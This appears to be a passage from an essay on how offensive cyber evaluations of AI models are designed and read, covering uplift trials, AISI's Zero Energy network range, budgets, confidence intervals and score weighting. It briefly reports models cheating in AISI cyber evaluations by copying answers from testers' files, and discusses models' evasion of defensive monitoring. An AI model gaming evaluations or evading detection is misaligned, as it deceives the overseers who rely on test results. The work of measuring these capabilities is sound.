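Participants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, against 27% for those with less. Among people with little security knowledge but much AI experience, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with little of either. Tang and colleagues infer that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. I would be cautious about this, because they measured AI experience by how many security challenges participants said they had already solved with AI.

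Anyone who counts as experienced on that measure already has a record of solving such puzzles.

The comparison between teams and agents has its own weaknesses. The agent could type commands directly and install tools as needed, while the participants worked through a chat window, so the difference in scaffold may explain as much of the difference in results as human involvement does. The agent was also the best of 12 configurations, and the median one solved only three or four challenges.

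### Trials of uplift

The tests so far ask what a person adds to a model. Uplift is what the model adds to a person:

uplift = success rate with the AI and ordinary tools − success rate with ordinary tools only

According to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers usually assign participants to the groups at random. The comparison group, which works without the AI, needs ordinary tools because real attackers have them. Suppose 50% of novices succeed with an AI, 40% with a search engine and public security tools, and 10% with nothing. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but it would be measured as 40 if the comparison group had no tools.

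RAND, a US research organisation, has run a human trial of this kind for offensive tasks, summarised in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Novices and more technical users had up to eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. The uplift was not statistically significant, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges.

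Small trials can easily miss a large effect, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the AI made no difference. Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed without an AI and 6 of 20 succeed with one. The success rate has tripled, but a gap at least that large would occur about 24% of the time even if the AI made no difference (Fisher's exact test). Reports should therefore give the range of effects consistent with the data as well as whether the result is significant.

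Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to get around hung processes. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges.

That conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference from nearly unassisted runs, and RAND's summary mentions no novices in the retest. A novice might choose a worse prompt, misread a result or fail to notice that a process has hung. The retest also changed both the models and the way they were used, so it can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting the model type its own commands. The missing experiment is a randomised trial that gives some novices a current agent and others ordinary tools.

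### From an unassisted score to uplift

How far can a tester get without such a trial? If a person can start the same agent with the same tools and budget, and then leaves it alone, they should succeed at least as often as the agent does by itself. This gives a lower bound:

uplift ≥ agent's unassisted success rate − person's success rate with ordinary tools

The same unassisted score has different implications for different attackers. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time on its own. For a novice who succeeds 5% of the time with ordinary tools, the uplift is at least 55 percentage points. For a professional who succeeds 70% of the time, the lower bound is −10 points, which doesn't show whether the agent would raise their success rate, though it might still save them many hours. The bound also holds only if the person leaves the agent alone, which many of the contestants in the university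 study did not or could not do.

RAND's inference about novices follows this reasoning, as would any inference about uplift from Zero Energy.

Failure supports no equivalent upper bound. Imagine an attack with three steps, and suppose that success at each step is independent of the others.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Novice with ordinary tools | 10% | 10% | 90% | 1% |
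| Each step done by whichever is better at it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

The human and the model almost always fail alone, but together they succeed nearly three times in four. The uplift is 72 percentage points, though the model scores only 4% unassisted. Real pairs will not divide the work so neatly, but the challenge that needed a display was a mild case of the same problem. The agent could do nearly all the work but could not get past one obstacle.

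### The Beam report's use of a proxy

Developers nevertheless use unassisted scores as evidence about uplift. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a cyber risk assessment of the company's first open-weight model. The company ran Beam on 50 challenges supplied by Irregular, of which 40 tested individual skills and 10 were long, multi-stage scenarios. Beam worked without human help and could run up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Reflection AI argues that the long scenarios are a meaningful proxy for uplift because they require autonomy and are difficult from end to end.

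Beam solved 9 of 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. It also failed most of the long scenarios. Reflection AI compares Beam's performance to that of a capable assistant for routine work rather than an autonomous operator, and rates the cyber risk as "Limited". In a separate external evaluation, Irregular reported that Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, and that it completed no long scenarios. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled operators limited assistance on narrow tasks.

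There is a reasonable case for the proxy. Software can grade the runs exactly, and other models can take the same test under the same conditions. Human trials are slow, and the models in them soon go out of date. RAND's trial used chatbots from August 2025, and by April 2026 agents were solving the same challenges. Human trials can also be very noisy. In a small biological-risk trial run by Reflection AI, ten people used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi mean would have been 1.1.

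The rating is also relative, since "Limited" means Beam does not materially expand the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose. A tester can support that claim by showing that comparable models get similar scores, without knowing how much any of them helps a person. This is probably the best argument for the practice, though it assumes that models with similar unassisted scores give people similar help.

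The argument fails when it treats a low score as evidence of low uplift. Reflection AI describes strong performance on such challenges as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift. It is right that strong performance is not sufficient, since the challenges are isolated and have no active defenders, but "necessary" is too strong, because a failed run may have stalled at a single step that a person could manage. Beam failed about half the medium challenges and most of the long scenarios, and a log of where each run stopped would be better evidence about uplift than the totals are.

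An easy improvement would be to retry a sample of the failed challenges with a human helper, as the contest organisers did. This would show whether the model had been missing a small part of the solution or most of it, but it would not measure uplift because there would be no comparison group.

### Designing a fair comparison

A good design runs the same tasks under several conditions. In the following invented example, there are 40 tasks and everyone has ordinary tools.

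| Condition | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16 | 40% |
| Agent alone, with extra time and neutral prompts to continue | 20 | 50% |
| Novice without the agent | 4 | 10% |
| Novice with the agent | 22 | 55% |
| Expert without the agent | 24 | 60% |
| Expert with the agent | 30 | 75% |

An expert raises the agent's success rate from 40% to 75%. Of that 35-point gain, 10 points come from extra time and prompting, and 25 come from the expert's knowledge. The novice adds only five points beyond the extra time. But the novice gains more from using the agent, succeeding 45 points more often than when working alone, compared with 15 points for the expert. Reporting only that "human assistance" raised the score does not distinguish between these gains.

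The assisted and unassisted runs have to use the same tasks because differences in difficulty can easily exceed the effect of help. If the assisted runs had used easier tasks, the table would show a gain even if the helpers had done nothing. Using the same tasks also lets the tester compare results on each one. In the university contest, only the five challenges that the agent had failed could show whether help improved its results, since it had already solved the other 12.

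The report should state who helped the agent, what they knew about security and whether they had worked with it before. The results from the developers who retried the five challenges indicate what an expert attacker could do, but they are a poor guide to what a novice could do.

A helper who has read the solution can lead any agent to it. To limit this, evaluators can write hints in advance, order them from vague to specific, and record how many the agent needed. Every model then gets the same hints, but fixed hints can't address an unexpected mistake. A live helper can respond to such mistakes, but should work without seeing the solution. With either method, evaluators should log repairs to the test machine separately from advice about the attack.

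**Extra time and compute.** Assisted runs tend to last longer, and a retry gives the agent another chance. To control for this, the agent in the second row of the table gets the same total budget and number of attempts as in an assisted run, with a neutral message wherever a helper would have spoken. In the 20-task example for the assisted evaluation, the agent failed 12 tasks in the first round. If a fresh unaided attempt would have solved two of them, retrying only the failures would have raised the number of successes from eight to ten without any help.

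**Practice effects.** People remember a puzzle they have solved, so the same person cannot attempt it both with and without the agent. The tester can assign different people to each condition, or give each person different tasks in each condition and vary which tasks are assisted from person to person. A model can start afresh if its scaffold keeps no notes from earlier runs, but the target must also be reset. In RAND's retest, one AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. If an assisted run followed an unassisted one on the same machine, the person could be credited with work from the first run.

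## The conditions that an unassisted result depends on

A tester who removes all human help still has to choose where the system starts, what defends the target, how long a run may last and what counts as success. Each choice can change the result. AISI's Zero Energy range is a useful case because three models were tested on the same network without help and the results were all or nothing.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

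Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security, the network has three separate Windows account systems: corporate, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that detects and blocks malicious activity (endpoint protection).

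The models started on a machine with a network connection but no account. Their goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research system's built-in administrator. The hash would give them control of the system's Windows machines. They received only this objective, much like the "high level desired goal" in OpenAI's *path to astra*, which sets out the company's Critical threshold.

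| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the network, unlike "The Last Ones", has no planted route to the goal. This affects how to interpret failures as well as successes. A model may fail because no route exists, whereas a model that fails on a network with a planted route has missed something that was there. Testers also have no agreed list of steps for scoring partial progress, which a planted route would give them.

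A success proves that there was a complete route through the range. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review had not found one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would finish the range.

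### Where the run starts

The router misconfiguration let the models skip the first stage of the attack, breaking in from outside. The chance of a complete attack is the product of two chances:

P(whole attack) = P(getting in) × P(taking over the network once inside)

Zero Energy provides evidence about only the second factor. Suppose a model gets in 20% of the time and, once inside, takes over 95% of the time, so that it completes the whole attack 19% of the time. In 12 runs, it would succeed about twice if it started outside and about 11 times if it started inside. A reader might wrongly conclude from the first result that the model was poor at attacking networks, or from the second that strong outer defences were useless.

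This is a good reason to test the two starting positions separately, as AISI plans to do. Mathur reports that the next version will also have stronger network isolation. Testers should still be careful about multiplying the two results, because the inside start has to match what an intruder would have after getting in. For example, someone who enters with an employee's stolen password has an account, which the models on Zero Energy lacked.

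The same unplanned weakness was available in all 23 successful runs, so they can't show how often the models would succeed on a network without it. There is still a case for giving the models full credit, because spotting such weaknesses is part of an attacker's job. Real networks contain mistakes that their owners have missed, and Diario TI reports that AISI's own review missed this one.

### Defences, people and time

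AISI's ranges, as it described them in July 2026, had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. AISI had already said that it wanted to add endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, which could block an action, but no incident response, so nobody could investigate an alert, disconnect a machine or change a password.

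Speed matters much more when someone is watching. Diario TI reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks attacks of this kind would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. As a rough illustration, suppose that in every hour of activity there is a chance *d* that defenders notice the attack and stop it. The chance that an attack lasting *t* hours goes unstopped is

(1 − d)^t.

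If *d* is 5%, an attack that takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, goes unstopped 45% of the time, and one that takes 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, goes unstopped 11% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on an unwatched network could therefore perform very differently if defenders were watching. The 5% is invented, and real detection rates would vary from hour to hour. A model that knew about the defenders might also work more quietly, which could slow it down.

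AISI had also turned off some of Windows's built-in protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system and did not work well in AISI's virtual machines. The goal was a login secret, so turning off Credential Guard may have affected the result. AISI would need to repeat the runs with it on to find out how much.

The patches dated from before September 2026, and Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least two months behind on security fixes. Zero Energy would not meet a strict definition of a hardened target that requires current patches. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

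It is less clear whether some of the other differences made the attack easier or harder. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. Those services would have added defences for the models to overcome, but also weaknesses to exploit. The network was small, which left less to search, but it had none of the forgotten old systems that often help an attacker. It also had no real users, who could have been deceived but might also have noticed unusual activity.

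AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rates do not apply to the public versions.

### What counts as success

The goal was narrow, and the models did not have to steal research files, stay hidden for weeks or disrupt the company. Control of the research system would make some of these tasks easier, but the runs did not test whether the models could do them.

A narrow goal can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. If a model took over the corporate and management systems but never reached the research system, AISI would record a failure, although a real company would call that a disaster. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol means only that it never reached the administrator's password hash, and it may still have done damage on the way.

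Testers also need to check how a model reached the goal. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On a range with a single objective and no planted route, using a misconfigured router is a legitimate attack, but copying the answer from the tester's own files would be cheating. A report should give the number of successes that remain after someone has read the logs and excluded any cheating.

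### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI calls its findings a conservative estimate that "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. One reason is that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI infers that the models can probably do more than this range required. Help Net Security adds that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools as an attacker could.

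A success rate of 100% can't rise, so any improvement would appear only as faster or cheaper runs, or as success on harder networks. The result is a lower bound on what the models can do, but not on how often they would break into real companies, because the missing defenders, old patches and favourable start all made the range easier than it might have been.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result of zero likewise applies only to the configuration tested. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI said that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

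### Time limits and token budgets

Tighter time limits would have reduced the number of successes. The published median for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs was 15.4 hours, so a limit of that length would have halved its successes. The fastest run by any model took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so no model would have succeeded under a five-hour limit.

| Time limit | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 of 12 | 0 of 11 |
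| 15.4 hours | 6 of 12 | At most 5 of 11 |
| 42.6 hours | At least 6 of 12 | 6 of 11 |
| As tested | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |

The table assumes that the models would have worked the same way under a time limit. A model told that its time was short might have taken more risks and finished sooner. Even so, a tester with a five-hour limit could have reported that every model had failed Zero Energy.

Several headlines gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as five hours, which was the fastest of its 12 runs. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The fastest time also tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so it is a poor basis for comparing models with different numbers of runs.

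A token budget can end a run early, just as a time limit can. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap at that level would have cut off about half of its runs. The 2.5 million tokens that AISI has allowed on its CTF-style tasks would have covered only 3% of a median run. Elapsed time and tokens are still worth reporting separately, because a slow connection to the model lengthens a run without using more tokens.

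The choice of budget can also distort trends. AISI found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the cap changes the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. An invented example shows how the last of these can happen:

| Budget | Older model | Newer model | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
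| Large | 25% | 70% | 45 points |

Here the newer model makes much better use of a large budget, so a tester who kept to the small budget would miss most of the improvement. In a separate study with Irregular, AISI concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. Evaluators can address this by publishing the solve rate at several budgets and stating whether it was still rising at the largest budget.

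### Attempts and scaffolds

Allowing more attempts can raise a score without any change in the model. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

These figures also suggest that some tasks are much harder for the model than others, and that further attempts at those tasks help little. If every attempt had an independent 88% chance of success, the model would solve 1 − 0.12⁴, or 99.98%, of tasks within four attempts. That would leave about 2 failures in 10,000 tasks, but the reported rate leaves 80. A tester therefore can't reliably calculate the four-attempt score from the one-attempt score.

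A single report can use different counting rules for different results. Irregular counts a small challenge as solved if GPT-6 Astra solved it at least once, which gives 20 of 22, or 91%. For CyScenarioBench, its suite of complete attack workflows, Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The small challenges may well be easier, but the counting rule could account for the whole gap between 91% and 59%, since a 59% chance of success on each independent attempt gives a 93% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

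The more useful count depends on the attack. Someone analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can try again as often as they like, so success within four attempts is a reasonable measure. On a live network, a failed first attempt may alert the defenders, so the success rate for a single attempt is more useful.

A different scaffold can change results just as much. The university contest suggests this, since its 12 configurations used only three models but their results varied widely. "GPT-5.6 Sol failed" therefore means only that the model failed with AISI's scaffold and budget.

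### Cost per attempt and cost per success

The cost of an attempt is what the tester spends on one run, whether or not it works. The cost of a success also includes the failures along the way:

cost per success = total spent on all attempts / number of successes

An agent that costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $500 per success. An agent that costs $168 per attempt and always succeeds is about three times as expensive per attempt but about a third as expensive per success.

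Failed runs often cost more than successful ones, because a successful run stops at the goal while a failed one may continue until the budget runs out. If attempts are independent, have the same success rate *p*, and cost *s* when they succeed and *f* when they fail, the expected cost per success is

s + f × (1 − p) / p.

Suppose a success costs $168, a failure costs $400 and *p* is 30%. The formula gives $1,101. Dividing $168 by 30% gives only $560, which would be correct only if a failure also cost $168.

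Every completed run on Zero Energy succeeded, so failed runs added nothing to the cost of using the Astra models there, apart from whatever GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run cost. But the published figures are medians, and an attacker planning a large campaign would need the mean, because multiplying a median by the number of runs doesn't give the total cost. Three runs costing $50, $168 and $700 have a median of $168 and a mean of $306.

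GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, so it has no cost per success. For such a model, the informative figure is the total spent on its attempts.

AISI's cost figures cover tokens at public prices. They leave out the computers the agent works from, the labour of building a scaffold, and whatever an attacker would have to do to get the model without its safeguards.

### What 12 out of 12 establishes

Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that a model always succeeds. A model that succeeds in 90% of runs would have about a 28% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.9¹²).

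The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For *x* successes in *n* runs, the lower 95% limit is the success rate at which *x* or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. When every run succeeds, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is simple to calculate. The chance of *n* successes in a row is pⁿ, so for 12 runs

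p¹² = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/12) = 0.735, or about 74%.

The table shows the method applied to Zero Energy and two smaller results. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's figures for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on two earlier ranges.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
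| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| The same, if the interrupted run counts as a failure, 11 of 12 | 92% | 62% to 99.8% |
| Newer Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Newer Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |

The last two intervals overlap so much that these counts alone can't establish which range was harder for the model. Small samples can separate extreme results but not results in the middle. A model that failed all 12 attempts, for example, would have an interval from 0% to 26%, which does not overlap with GPT-6.2 Astra's.

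Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. As a general rule, though, leaving out interrupted runs can raise a model's score, because long runs are more exposed to faults and may also be the ones most likely to fail the task. It is safest to report the counts both with and without interrupted runs.

Showing that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time would take 36 runs without a failure, the point at which the lower limit of the interval first passes 90%. At the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, these runs would cost about $6,000, and doing them one after another would take about 23 days. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves effort, but the formula above assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance.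 If the results determine when to stop, the interval has to account for the stopping rule.

### What independence assumes

The calculation treats each run as a separate trial with the same chance of success. For this to hold, the tester has to reset the network and the agent's notes before each run and keep the model, scaffold and budget the same. RAND's retest showed the need for resets when one model used another's progress.

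An unassisted result can also depend on whether attempts run at the same time. Overlap is not a problem if every run has its own copy of the network, but a shared machine or a shared fault could make the results correlated. By Diario TI's dates, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra within 96 hours. Six of the twelve runs took at least 15.4 hours each and the other six at least 5.3 hours each, which adds up to more than 120 hours, so some must have overlapped.

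Dependence between runs reduces the amount of evidence. As an extreme case, suppose 12 runs took place in four batches of three, and the runs in each batch always succeeded or failed together. The tester would have only four independent observations, and the lower limit would be 0.025^(1/4), or 40%, instead of 74%.

### Twelve runs on one network

Even if the runs were fully independent, the interval would cover only chance variation between runs on Zero Energy as AISI built it. It would not account for how Zero Energy differs from other networks, which is a larger source of uncertainty. More runs would not fix this, because each would have the same router fault, old patches and absence of defenders.

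If a model can always break into three of ten companies and never into the other seven, its success rate across the ten is 30%. But a tester who happens to copy one of the three will see the model succeed in 12 of 12 runs, with a confidence interval from 74% to 100%.

For a claim about companies in general, the sample size is the number of networks tested, and AISI tested one. One success in one trial gives a lower confidence limit of 2.5% on the success rate, and even that assumes Zero Energy was drawn at random from real networks, which it was not. Haigh's judgement that the newest models could perhaps compromise some share of British enterprise networks therefore rests on the NCSC's knowledge of how those networks are run as well as on the test.

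To estimate that share directly, a tester would need a varied set of networks with a few runs on each. The main obstacle is the effort of building them. Zero Energy took five months to build and lasted for one round of testing, and Infobae reports that AISI is concerned models may overtake new ranges before they are finished.

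## What an average over unlike tasks conceals

One network can't represent all networks, so evaluators usually run a model on many tasks and report its average score as a percentage. This average is easy to interpret only if the tasks are alike, and in cyber evaluations they rarely are. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines five kinds of test. It found that leading models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20–40% in multi-step contests against an opponent, so a single score of 50% would describe neither ability.

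### The weights behind a score

An overall score of this kind is a weighted sum of the solve rates in each group of tasks:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the solve rate in the first group, w₁ is that group's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a tester runs two models at three autonomy levels: assisted, supervised (a person only approves or blocks the model's actions) and unassisted. The solve rates in this example are invented.

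| | Assisted | Supervised | Unassisted | Score, equal weights | Score, 60/20/20 | Score, 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 56% | 28% |
| Model B | 45% | 40% | 35% | 40% | 42% | 38% |

With weights of 60/20/20, Model A's score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 56. A tester who puts most of the weight on assisted runs finds A ahead by 14 points, and one who puts it on unassisted runs finds B ahead by 10. Neither tester has made a mistake. Model A is very useful to a person who can guide it but nearly useless alone, while B scores only ten points lower without a person's help. An official worried about criminals working faster would want to know about A, and one worried about attacks that run unattended would want to know about B. Neither official could learn this from a score of 40% for both models.

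Often nobody has chosen the weights. If a tester pools all the runs and divides successes by attempts, each group's weight is its share of the runs. Unassisted runs don't need a helper, so the tester may do many more of them, which alone would favour Model B.

Equal weights can also favour one model, depending on how the tester groups the runs. Suppose the tester splits the unassisted runs into CTFs and cyber ranges, and each model's score on the CTFs is the same as its score on the ranges. Equal weights over the four groups would give A 32.5% and B 38.75%, so the two models would no longer tie, even though no result had changed.

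A model that does better in every group has the higher average under any weights, as long as both models are scored with the same weights. Suppose Model C scores 85%, 35% and 15% at the three levels, five points above Model A at each. If C's tester uses weights of 20/20/60 and A's tester uses 60/20/20, C averages 33% and A averages 56%, so readers who compared only these two figures would pick the weaker model.

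### What went into 86 of 226

FrontierCyber, a suite built by Irregular, shows how much a total score can leave out. Each challenge gives the model a security objective and a real system, such as a phone or a database, with no planted flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

| Difficulty tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 |
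| Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All | 15% | 38% | 23 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol in every tier, so no weighting would put Sol ahead. But the gain could be anything from 0 to 49 points, depending on the weights.

Irregular's assessment doesn't give the number of challenges in each tier, so readers can't recompute the total or tell which tiers produced the 52 extra solves. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, puts the Elite tier at seven challenges, but the other tier sizes are still missing. If the tier percentages are shares of challenges solved, both of the following made-up suites match every published figure after rounding.

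| Difficulty tier | Suite X: Sol | Suite X: Astra | Suite Y: Sol | Suite Y: Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 of 35 | 22 of 35 | 7 of 49 | 31 of 49 |
| Medium | 12 of 81 | 24 of 81 | 19 of 124 | 37 of 124 |
| Hard | 17 of 103 | 40 of 103 | 8 of 46 | 18 of 46 |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Hard challenges account for 23 of the 52 extra solves in suite X but only 10 in suite Y. Irregular could settle this by publishing the tier sizes.

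The Elite tier makes up only 3% of the suite. If a future model solved all seven Elite challenges and otherwise matched Astra, its total would be only 41%, compared with Astra's 38%, even though this would be a major advance. By the exact binomial method, a score of zero on seven challenges is compatible with a success rate of up to 41% on similar challenges, so it doesn't establish that a model can't do this kind of work.

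Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the company assigns the tiers before any model runs. It predicts difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely others have examined the code, the strength of the defences and the likely number of steps. Irregular does not plant flaws in the code, so nobody knows the true difficulty in advance. Some predictions may be wrong, or the features that slow people down may matter less to a model. Chance could also explain the result. In suites X and Y, a gap as large as Astra's would occur about one time in four or five even if the two tiers were equally hard. Irregular checks its predictions against the results afterwards and advises readers to judge capability across the whole suite.

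The total also combines two kinds of challenge. Some use current software, where the model may have to find a new flaw. Others use an old version with a known flaw and test whether the model can exploit it. Irregular labels the two kinds separately because they measure different abilities, but its tier results for Astra combine them, so the total of 86 solves is not a count of zero-days.

Even new flaws differ in how much they matter, but a count of solved challenges gives each one the same weight. One that Astra found in a widely used database let it run code on the server. Another, in a browser's JavaScript engine, let it run code inside the browser process, but the test had switched off the content sandbox, a protective barrier that a real attacker would usually need a further flaw to get past.

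Failed attempts also differ in how far they get. A model may find a real flaw without reaching the objective, so Irregular plants markers to detect such progress and credits it separately from full solutions. On one phone, for example, Irregular installed an app with a distinctive name that a browser has no legitimate way to learn. If a model working through the browser outputs that name, it has probably accessed information the browser was not meant to reach.

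Irregular considers two models comparable only if they are tested on the same snapshot of the suite and at the same time, because real software changes. A flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which would make the challenge easier. In its assessment of Astra, Irregular confirms that both models were tested on the same snapshot but doesn't say when the runs took place.

### A skill that did not improve

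Irregular's Atomic Challenges test individual skills. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives Irregular's results for that model, so figures are available for three successive models.

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Average, equal weights | 81% | 77% | 84% |

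Evasion is the ability to avoid detection by defensive software and methods, and Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* treats it as part of operational security. The evasion score barely changed between Sol and Astra, while the average score rose by seven points. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less reliable because Irregular may have changed the suite between evaluations.

An average lets perfect scores in two skills make up for a weak score in the third, evasion. On a monitored network they might not, since defenders who detect an intruder early can stop the attack before the intruder uses the other skills. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Both unsolved challenges must be in evasion, because a skill with an average of 100% can't include an unsolved challenge.

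Good results on separate skills don't guarantee that a model can combine them. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short, self-contained tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. AISI therefore gives the lag between open and closed models as a range of 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in all four difficulty tiers of the short tasks, so an average over those tasks alone would conceal little.

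Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* also reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but such tests would overstate what a model can do in a real attack if it can't combine its skills.

### Average success and "solved at least once"

The way testers count repeated attempts can conceal as much as the weights do. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a given task on each independent attempt, two common measures are:

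average success = the mean of p over all tasks

expected share solved at least once in k attempts = the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks

The average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose Model D always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while Model E has a 20% chance of solving each of the ten. D's average success rate is 60% and E's is 20%. With ten independent attempts at each task, D still solves 60% of the tasks at least once, but E solves 89% on average.

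Published results for CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, include both measures. The last column is the average success rate divided by the share of scenarios solved. If every scenario has equal weight, this is the average success rate on the solved scenarios alone.

| Model | Solved at least once | Average success, all scenarios | Average success, solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
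| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 (90%) | 59% | 66% |

On a scenario that GPT-5.4 had "solved", a new attempt would succeed only about one time in five. The number of solved scenarios also understates the progress from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. It rose from five to seven, while average success nearly tripled, mostly because GPT-5.5 was more reliable. Astra's row is only roughly comparable with the others because the suite had 10 scenarios by then instead of 11.

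OpenAI uses an especially generous rule on its own cyber range, running each scenario 16 times and recording a pass if at least one run succeeds. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, or 93%, but that score doesn't show how reliably it succeeded. A model that succeeded in one run in 16 on average would still pass a scenario 64% of the time, and one that succeeded in one run in five would pass 97% of the time.

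The rule also makes small changes hard to interpret. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of these scenarios and its successor GPT-5.4 passed 73%. The whole difference comes from one scenario about evading a firewall, which GPT-5.4 failed and GPT-5.5 later passed. If GPT-5.4's true success rate on that scenario were 5% per run, it would fail all 16 runs 44% of the time.

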